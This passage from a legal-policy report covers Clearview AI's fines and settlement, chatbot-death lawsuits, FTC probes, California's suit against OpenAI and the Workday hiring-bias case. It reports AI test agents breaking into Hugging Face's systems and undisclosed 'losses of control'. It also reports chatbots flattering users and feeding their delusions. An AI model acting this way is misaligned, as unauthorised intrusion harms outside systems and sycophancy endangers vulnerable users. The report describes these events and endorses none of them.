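The Seventh Circuit threw out the approval on 13 July 2026, but it rejected both these main objections. Judge David Hamilton wrote that the class was unlikely to win an injunction, partly because the ACLU already had one, and that an uncertain stake was acceptable when the alternative was probably bankruptcy. He left it to the "political branches" to decide whether society should allow Clearview's business.

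The deal failed because nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would receive one share. Every class representative who approved it also belonged to a group that would receive more. All eight original representatives had refused to agree to the settlement, and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four others, which Hamilton called a potential "red flag".

The case went back to Coleman. The parties can negotiate again, with separate representatives, or go to trial. If they reach a similar deal, Coleman must look at Clearview's finances herself. The ruling does not bar other plaintiffs from accepting equity from a company that cannot pay in cash, but it left this class with no money more than six years after the first suits.

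### The European fines

In May 2021 four privacy groups filed complaints about Clearview in five countries. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* records the results. Clearview had no establishment in the EU, so the GDPR's one-stop shop did not apply. Britain had left the EU but kept its own version of that law. The Netherlands later opened a separate case.

| Country | Date of decision | Penalty |
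|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 23 May 2022 | £7,552,800 |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million for not complying with the earlier decision |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million |

The four EU countries' penalties add up to €95.7 million. Austria's authority also found Clearview's conduct illegal but did not impose a fine.

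The authorities agreed that face vectors are biometric data, which the GDPR specially protects, and that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting them. Italy's Garante rejected the company's claim of legitimate interest. It also banned Clearview from scraping more data about people in Italy, ordered it to delete the data it already had and told it to appoint a representative in the EU, according to *Facial recognition* (2022), a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website. Greece issued a similar ban and deletion order. France gave Clearview two months to comply with its order and added the second penalty when the company sent no proof of compliance.

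By April 2025 Clearview had not paid any of the fines, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia. Clearview has no offices or assets in the EU to seize, and no treaty lets a European authority collect such a fine in the United States. The Greek consulate in New York tried to serve the decision on Clearview, but nobody came to receive it. Greek officials told Solomon that they had chosen the maximum fine for its symbolic value and never expected to collect it.

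Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said that the GDPR did not cover the company because it had no premises or customers in the EU, and he called the Dutch fine "unenforceable". But the GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people there, and the authorities considered that Clearview did so. Hoan Ton-That, then the chief executive, argued that the company could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not show a person's citizenship. This is a real difficulty, but the company created it by collecting photographs of faces without checking whose they were.

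### What regulators and campaigners tried next

Guido Scorza, a commissioner at the Italian authority, said in April 2025 that he was working with the FTC to notify Clearview officially, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. France's CNIL had reportedly approached the FTC too. Such cooperation depends on what the American agency is willing and legally able to do.

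The Dutch authority turned to people it might be able to reach, warning Dutch organisations that they could face penalties for using Clearview and beginning to examine whether the company's directors were personally liable. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that directors can be liable under Dutch law if they know about a violation, have the power to stop it and choose not to (Biometric Update, *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*).

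On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some data protection violations crimes, and prosecutors can pursue individuals across the EU. A manager who travelled to Europe might then be arrested, which is a more practical threat than an uncollectable fine. Prosecutors had announced no outcome by early December 2026.

Britain is the only country in this group where Clearview appealed. A tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023, ruling that the regulator, the Information Commissioner, lacked jurisdiction over services to foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal largely reversed that decision in October 2025 and held that British data protection law covers Clearview. Clearview appealed to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself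 monitors people's behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states puts that work outside the law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). They had not published a judgment by early December.

Because Clearview took part in the British proceedings, a ruling for the Commissioner would settle how far British law covers foreign scrapers. By contrast, Clearview has neither challenged nor paid the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch fines. Even after winning, the Commissioner would have to find a way to collect from a company in New York.

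### The FTC's order against Rite Aid

In December 2023 the FTC brought a case against a user of face recognition, the American drugstore chain Rite Aid. Its complaint alleged that from 2012 to 2020 the company used the technology in hundreds of stores to identify people it suspected of having shoplifted before. Rite Aid had filled its watch list with poor-quality pictures and had not tested the system's accuracy. The software produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. Employees followed customers around, accused them in front of others and, in one case, searched an 11-year-old girl.

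No federal statute sets rules for face recognition in shops, so the FTC relied on its general power over unfair practices. Rite Aid settled, and the consent order banned it from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them. If it used another biometric security system, it would have to test for errors and bias, tell customers, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. Alvaro Bedoya, then a commissioner, presented these terms as a baseline for other companies.

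The FTC order covers problems that BIPA, the Illinois statute, largely does not. BIPA requires companies to get consent, so a system that regularly misidentifies Black customers can comply if everyone has signed a form. The order, however, gave the wrongly accused customers no money and no right to sue.

The order did little to change Rite Aid's behaviour. The company disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the technology in 2020, before the investigation began. It closed its last stores in October 2025. Any remaining effect must come from other retailers that followed the terms, which is hard to measure because few American shops have to disclose that they use face recognition.

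### Which measures changed Clearview's conduct

Clearview's customer list is the strongest evidence of change. Businesses such as Walmart and Bank of America had used Clearview, according to noyb, and Macy's was a defendant in the American class action. The Seventh Circuit found that Clearview has served only government agencies and their contractors since the ACLU settlement "at the latest."

The lawsuits probably pushed Clearview out of the private market before the settlement did. In May 2020, while opposing a preliminary injunction in one of the Illinois suits, Clearview told the court that it was cancelling private customers' accounts. Bad publicity may also have contributed. The settlement made the change binding, so the company cannot return to the private market when attention fades.

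State legislatures have also had some influence. To comply with new state privacy laws, Clearview either extended its opt-out to a state's residents, as in California and Virginia, or stopped doing business in the state. New York had not passed such a law by July 2026, and its residents had no opt-out. An opt-out helps only people who have heard of Clearview and take the trouble to opt out.

None of the measures has stopped the scraping. Clearview claimed to have more than three billion facial images in 2021, over ten billion in 2022 and over 60 billion by October 2025, so its database kept growing despite every European deletion order. The Dutch authority complained that earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct. In a separate case, though, Clearview told Hamburg's authority that it had deleted certain data.

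European regulators may have had more success with Clearview's customers than with the company itself. Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police in 2021 for using Clearview, and by 2024 the company said it had no customers in the EU. Fear of such fines is a plausible reason, though Clearview may also have avoided the EU market to support its argument that the GDPR does not apply to it.

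Clearview still does business with American police. Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs, a federal agency, was already using Clearview before it sought six accounts for missing-person investigations. In September 2026 the company was testing a tool that uses a face match to find a person's possible addresses, employers and associates, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. BIPA's exemption for government contractors protects much of this work, and the ban on sales to the Illinois police expires in May 2027.

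The deletion orders seem to worry Clearview more than the fines do. The company argued before the Court of Appeal in London that having to delete the data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If it cannot separate British faces from the rest, it could fully obey such an order only by giving up most of its database.

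## Lawsuits over harm from chatbots and AI agents

The first families to sue over deaths they blamed on chatbots relied on tort law, the mostly judge-made rules about who must pay for an injury. Clearview's opponents in Illinois had a statute that covered face scans, but in 2024 no state had a law on how a chatbot should respond to a user who talks about suicide. Tort law differs from state to state, and federal judges normally apply state law in such cases.

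The families' main complaint is that companies designed their chatbots to keep people talking and left out protections for vulnerable users. In a 2025 filing, lawyers in seven of the cases against OpenAI objected to features including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, availability at any hour, and sycophancy, the tendency to mirror and affirm whatever the user feels.

### The legal hurdles

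Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. It traditionally covers goods such as cars and power tools, but not services, whose providers are liable only if they were negligent. Judges have struggled to place software in either group. In 2023 a California state judge decided that Facebook was more like a service. Later that year a federal judge in the same state declined to classify social media platforms as a whole and looked at each disputed function separately. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

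A second article in the National Law Review predicts that this label will decide the cases if a court accepts it. That seems too strong, since the families also claim negligence, which applies to services as well, though they would then have to prove carelessness. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, avoid this question by treating software as a product.

The plaintiff must also show that the design was defective. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Nobody programs a chatbot's individual sentences, and even its developers can't fully explain why it chooses certain words, so the faulty part is hard to identify. But companies do choose whether a chatbot has a memory or checks a user's age. Safer alternatives to those choices are easy to describe, although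 plaintiffs may find it hard to show that one would have saved a particular person.

The First Amendment's protection of speech can also defeat a tort claim, because damages punish speech much as a fine would. In the 1980s, American judges dismissed suits by families who blamed rock songs for suicides. AI companies want the same protection for chatbots. Their opponents reply that a program has no message of its own to express, and that a chatbot, unlike a song, adapts its answers to each person. The companies can also invoke their users' right to receive information, whoever produces it.

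Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. This is why people defamed in a Facebook post generally cannot sue Facebook. A chatbot company looks more like an author, because its own software composes the answer. The company could argue that the model only rearranges other people's text, but this is weak when the text is a personal reply to a teenager. The two members of Congress who wrote the section have said it does not cover generative AI, though their opinion does not bind judges.

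Finally, the plaintiff must prove that the chatbot caused the harm. When someone has died, this means showing that the death probably would not have happened without the chatbot and that the company could have foreseen it. Judges traditionally treated suicide as the person's own decision, and so not legally caused by anyone else, but they have made exceptions. Saved conversations give both sides far more evidence than is usual in such cases. A jury can also divide the blame, as one did in 2025 after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot.

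### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III of Florida began using it in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14. He became attached to a character modelled on one from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and his mental health declined. He died by suicide in February 2024.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in federal court that October. Both founders had previously worked at Google and had since returned. Garcia alleged that the app presented its characters as real people, including as a lover, and was dangerously easy for a child to use. Her lawyers describe the suit as the first against an AI company over a death.

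The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly on First Amendment grounds, according to Futurism. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway denied most of the request but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had compared it with games and other media without explaining why words strung together by a language model count as speech.

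On product liability, Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Conway's conclusion that Character.AI was a product "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The lack of an age check could therefore count as a defect. Conway also allowed claims against Google over its alleged part in the technology.

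Free speech advocates objected strongly. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, called Judge Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory and noted that courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also considered the ruling a mistake. Their concern is reasonable, because if chatbot output is not speech at all, a state could punish a company for its chatbot's answers about politics. But Conway only postponed the question until there was more evidence.

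Her distinction between the app and its ideas may prove more useful, though it will be hard to apply to sycophancy. A missing age check has nothing to do with ideas, but a lawyer trying to prove that a chatbot agreed too readily with a desperate boy has to show the jury what the chatbot wrote.

Character Technologies asked for an early appeal, which Bibas had allowed in *Ross*, but Conway refused in July 2025. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle on confidential terms. No higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

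The settlement left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, whether Section 230 applies, and whether the app caused Sewell's death. Conway's order has still shown other plaintiffs how to get past a motion to dismiss, by challenging the software's features and saying as little as possible about the chatbot's output.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court on 26 August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law.

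The Raines claim that OpenAI's software can cut off a conversation automatically. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported their allegation that OpenAI used this ability to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. Proving this would help them show that a safer design was feasible.

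OpenAI's main defence is causation. In a November 2025 filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). A jury could believe all of this and still find the design defective, as the Raines allege, if ChatGPT recommended a helpline and then continued the same conversation.

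No jury has considered the question yet. By early 2026, a dozen similar suits were under way in four California counties. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), published on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog written mostly by law professors, summarised eight of them. Five of the eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four relied on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness.

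The plaintiffs in seven suits asked the court to place all the cases before one judge, and OpenAI supported them. The Raines objected, presumably because they did not want their case, the oldest, to wait for the others. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. His ruling, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), also put every case on hold, including any argument about whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a trial judge took over. Murphy decided only that the suits were complex and belonged together, so unlike Conway, he did not have to consider whether a chatbot is a product or its output is speech.

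The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family's son, Mathias Habib, was 15 when he died. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI will not be able to use the defence it raised against the Raines. The firm announced two other suits at the same time, concerning people who survived but say ChatGPT made them psychotic.

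Coordination should prevent 33 judges from ruling differently on the same questions, and it lets the families share the cost of experts and discovery. But one judge's early mistake could affect every case. No court had issued a final judgment by early December 2026, more than 15 months after the Raines sued. The relatives in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

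### The suits over the Greenwich murder-suicide

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. ChatGPT had allegedly told him that his friends wanted to kill him and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him.

Each estate filed its own suit that December. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in state court in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and the case became one of the 12 that Murphy coordinated. Adams was not using ChatGPT, but California has let bystanders sue over defective products since 1969. Soelberg's estate, represented by Emily Lyons, sued in federal court in the same city. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the estate alleges that OpenAI designed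 ChatGPT to flatter and validate users and failed to warn them of the danger.

OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the Lyons case under a doctrine that lets a federal court, in exceptional circumstances, step aside for a state case about the same dispute. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his "doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter". The mother's heirs might win in state court, for example, without a decision on whether OpenAI owed anything to her son's estate.

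Seeborg did not rule on anything else, including product liability, speech, Section 230 or causation. Two courts in San Francisco may therefore interpret the same conversations differently. Only an appeal could resolve their differences on state law, and only if California's highest court agreed to hear it.

A similar case in Florida has reached these questions. A widow sued OpenAI in federal court over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026 she argued that the First Amendment did not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

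Courts can act much faster when the danger is immediate. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had voluntarily suspended his account the day before. Within days, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco state court issued an order, limited to that account, requiring the company to keep it locked until a hearing in May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

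### What changed without a judgment

Companies made most of their changes for young users in 2025, while the courts were still considering preliminary questions. The companies also faced growing pressure from other sources at the time.

| Date | Pressure on the companies | Changes by the companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces stricter filters for minors and a prompt that directs users to a suicide helpline |
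| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI publishes plans for better safeguards the same day |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots | |
| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and Adam Raine's father testify in the US Senate | OpenAI says it is building a system to estimate users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI releases parental controls for ChatGPT |
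| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots | |
| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |

The evidence that a lawsuit had an effect is strongest for OpenAI, which published its safeguard plans on the day the Raines sued and released parental controls five weeks later. The controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the chatbot is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

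California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had also been pressing the company. In September 2025 he said he was "encouraged" by what it had done since the suit and by a conversation with Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Bonta had unusual leverage because he was reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure from a nonprofit into a more conventional company, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the Raines' suit alone.

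The lawsuits also generated much of the publicity about the two boys. Reporters could quote Adam's conversations because his parents had put them in a public complaint. Garcia (2025) used her Senate testimony to criticise chatbots whose memory builds "a psychiatric profile of our kids", and she attached papers from her own case. But publicity can push a company to act before any court does, and a company that fears bad press might make the same changes even if it expected to win at trial.

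Character.AI acted more slowly, keeping its chats open to teenagers for a year after Garcia sued. When it announced the ban, it cited recent news reports and questions from regulators, not the lawsuits. This explanation proves little, because a defendant has good reason to avoid crediting a lawsuit. But the timing also suggests that the suit alone was not enough.

State law played a smaller part in these first changes. California's law, signed in October 2025, took effect the following January. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to software. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law did not require Character.AI to ban minors from open-ended chats.

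A stricter California bill, which the governor vetoed, might have come close to requiring such a ban. Kelley Drye (2025), a law firm, quoted the bill's description of unsafe companion chatbots for children as "a reckless social experiment". Companies could still see that legislators were likely to try again, and some may have changed their products partly to avoid stricter rules. The law that did pass matters more now that the initial attention has faded, because it still binds companies if they withdraw their voluntary safeguards.

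Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) noted the lawsuits over the deaths of minors. Those lawsuits are a plausible cause, but the company had also lost its founders to Google in 2024 and closed its main feature to teenagers a year later. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company and makes anyone with an unpaid claim compete with its other creditors, so later plaintiffs could win and still receive very little.

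The bankruptcy also raised the question of who would get the users' conversations. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), officials from most states objected to selling them. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the service would keep running and user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The bankruptcy judge may therefore have more influence over what happens to these conversations than Conway did.

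### The FTC's study and subpoenas

The FTC began with a study. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from companion chatbots, test them for harm to children, enforce age limits and inform parents. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand such information without suspecting anyone of a violation.

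Unlike a lawsuit by one family, an order of this kind reaches several companies at once and makes them answer the same questions. It does not require them to change anything, and the reports can take a long time. The FTC ordered a similar study of social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. Character.AI went bankrupt 13 months after receiving its order.

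In 2026 the FTC began an investigation that could lead to enforcement, amid concern about security incidents that AI companies had not disclosed. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September. Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) later reported demands for testimony, including from people at other AI companies.

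The FTC is again relying on its general consumer-protection power, as it did against Rite Aid. That power covers deceptive statements, so if a company tells customers that it tests models under strict control and documents show otherwise, the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive without deciding how safe a model has to be. An awkward side effect is that companies that promise less are less exposed.

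Neither company has been found to have broken the law, and the investigation may end without a case. It could also end for political reasons, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can remove the commissioners running it.

### California v. OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue without waiting for the FTC. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states shared the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints were identical. Many of the claims resembled those that states had settled with Meta in August over teenagers' use of social media.

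California's suit, which Attorney General Bonta filed in San Francisco on 16 November, concerns how OpenAI tests its models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by developing such models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

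The state relies on two old laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance, which California put into its Civil Code in 1872, covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community, and lets officials ask a court to stop it. Bonta wants the court to end the alleged practices, order the repayment of improper gains, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each of two OpenAI entities, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

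This approach avoids most of the legal obstacles the families face. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California does not have to show that ChatGPT is a product or that anyone was injured. OpenAI's statements about its safety practices are plainly the company's speech, but the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI wrote the statements itself. Bonta mainly has to prove that the statements were likely to deceive the public, and he alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 losses of control but disclosed only 27.

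The nuisance claim is more difficult. A California appeals court upheld such a claim in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint. But Oklahoma's highest court rejected one over opioid painkillers in 2021, partly because it thought judges should not use nuisance law to regulate products. OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company did not interfere with a right shared by the public. Bonta would answer that the same testing methods put everyone with a connected computer at risk.

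The size of the penalty will depend on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts as one, the combined maximum for the two defendants is $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant if the judge instead counted each Californian whom the company misled and there were a million of them. California judges have some freedom in how they count violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $300 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge had counted the misleading communications one by one.

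An injunction would matter more than the money. In August, before Bonta's investigation became public, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. A court order could make those measures compulsory and add others, such as a duty to report every loss of control. It would bind only OpenAI, but other developers would have reason to study it, as companies study FTC orders.

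That would amount to a state rule on how to test advanced AI, without the public comment that an agency would normally have to invite. Bonta chose the defendant and the remedies, and he answers to California's voters. If he and OpenAI settle, they will negotiate the terms, and a judge will probably consider only whether they are fair and lawful. A competitor that wanted different testing rules, or an outside expert who thought the agreed ones were useless, would have no right to a hearing.

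## Hiring software and discrimination guidance

Many American employers use software to sort job applications, but the federal laws on job discrimination, mostly from the 1960s, do not mention it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) published guidance in 2022 and 2023 on how those laws apply to hiring software, then deleted it in January 2025. During the same period, a rejected applicant named Derek Mobley was suing Workday, which sells such software. The judge in his case has ruled on several of the questions the guidance covered, and her main rulings still stand.

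### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

An employer discriminates intentionally if it turns people away because of their race, sex or age. According to the EEOC, iTutorGroup did this with software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An employer can also be liable for disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that screens out a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a power company that required a high school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991.

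A plaintiff must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. In age cases, the employer can defend itself more easily, by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

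Hiring software can easily produce such a disparity without anyone intending it. A program that learns from a company's past hires may favour whatever those people had in common. Even if the program is not given an applicant's age or race, a graduation year is a good clue to age, and the name of a college can be a clue to race.

Employers often use the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978, to decide whether a disparity is large enough to matter. The rule compares the rates at which two groups pass a selection step. In an example from Raghavan and Kim (2026), 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants pass. The first rate is 74 per cent of the second, which is below the 80 per cent threshold, so the rule indicates a disparate impact.

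Raghavan and Kim stress that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule, and it would make a poor one because it ignores sample size. If 9 of 10 people in one group pass and 7 of 10 in the other, the ratio of pass rates is 78 per cent and the employer fails the test, although a difference of two people may be luck. If software screens 100,000 people from each group and passes 50 per cent of the first and 45 per cent of the second, the ratio is 90 per cent and meets the rule, although a difference of 5,000 people is far more than chance could explain. A vendor that screens applicants for thousands of employers could therefore satisfy the rule and still lose in court.

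### Whether a software vendor can be liable

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Starting in 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday to handle applications, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He complained to the EEOC in June 2021, and the agency dismissed the complaint in November 2022, according to Lexis Legal News. Workers can normally still sue after such a dismissal, and Mobley did so in February 2023.

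His first difficulty was that the federal statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday considered itself neither. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, partly for this reason, but let him try again.

The EEOC then supported Mobley in *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), filed that April. The agency took no position on whether his allegations were true but argued that, if true, they would make Workday liable in any of three ways: as an employment agency, as an indirect employer that controlled access to other companies' jobs, or as an agent of the employers. It cited its own guidance for the agent argument. Under that guidance, a vendor can be an agent if an employer gives it significant authority to act on the employer's behalf. Workday urged Lin to reject the brief as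 "inappropriately partisan", Law360 reported.

Lin accepted only the third theory, that Workday was an agent of the employers. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 12 July 2024, she ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself, and that she did not need to decide whether it was an indirect employer. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Appeals courts in other regions had already held that an outside company becomes an agent when an employer hands over a traditional function such as hiring, and Lin thought rejecting applicants was plainly such a function. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person who reads résumés.

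Not every software company is an agent under this reasoning. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday, by contrast, recommended some applicants and rejected others.

Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly built a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who bought it did not know about the screening. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would require the employer to know. Nobody would then be liable unless the vendor was.

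The ruling shows that a vendor can be liable but does not decide whether Workday is, because Lin had to assume that Mobley's account of the software was accurate. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday wanted a biased result. Her test will be hard to apply to a tool that only scores applicants and leaves the decision to a recruiter, who may or may not look at the score.

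Lin relied on the wording of the statutes and on earlier court decisions and did not cite the EEOC's guidance, so her ruling kept its full legal basis when the guidance disappeared six months later.

### How the EEOC's guidance disappeared

The EEOC had published two main documents. The first, in May 2022, concerned applicants with disabilities and advised employers to ask vendors how they had checked that a tool did not penalise traits linked to a disability. The second, *Select Issues* (2023), explained how to check hiring tools for disparate impact on grounds such as race and sex. It described the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb and warned that passing it might not be enough.

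The 2023 document took effect on the chair's approval, without a vote of the commissioners. On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump ordered agencies to review policies based on his predecessor's AI order. The EEOC removed its AI documents the following Monday, according to *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (Cullen, 2025). The guidance on race and sex had been in place for 20 months. Acting chair Andrea Lucas was reversing years of policy before the commission had enough members to vote on major actions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Return Upends EEOC's Enforcement Agenda at Record Speed*.

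In 2026 the National Law Review found that one page, on AI and disability, was still online, but its links to the detailed guidance were broken.

The deletion did not change anyone's legal duties. Joseph Lockinger, a lawyer for employers, told Cullen that the documents had largely explained that existing laws apply when a company uses AI. Another employers' lawyer, Adam Forman, advised companies to keep consulting the withdrawn text, but they could no longer be sure the agency would judge them by that text. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said companies were not used to "whiplash like this between administrations".

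A second order had more serious consequences for applicants. On 23 April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, calling the theory "wholly inconsistent with the Constitution". The EEOC planned to close every pending charge that relied on disparate impact alone by the end of September and to send the workers who filed them letters allowing them to sue, according to *The EEOC’s Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* (2025). Lucas promised that the agency would "fully and robustly comply" with the order. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) concludes that the agency cannot comply and also bring cases over neutral hiring tools that produce unequal results.

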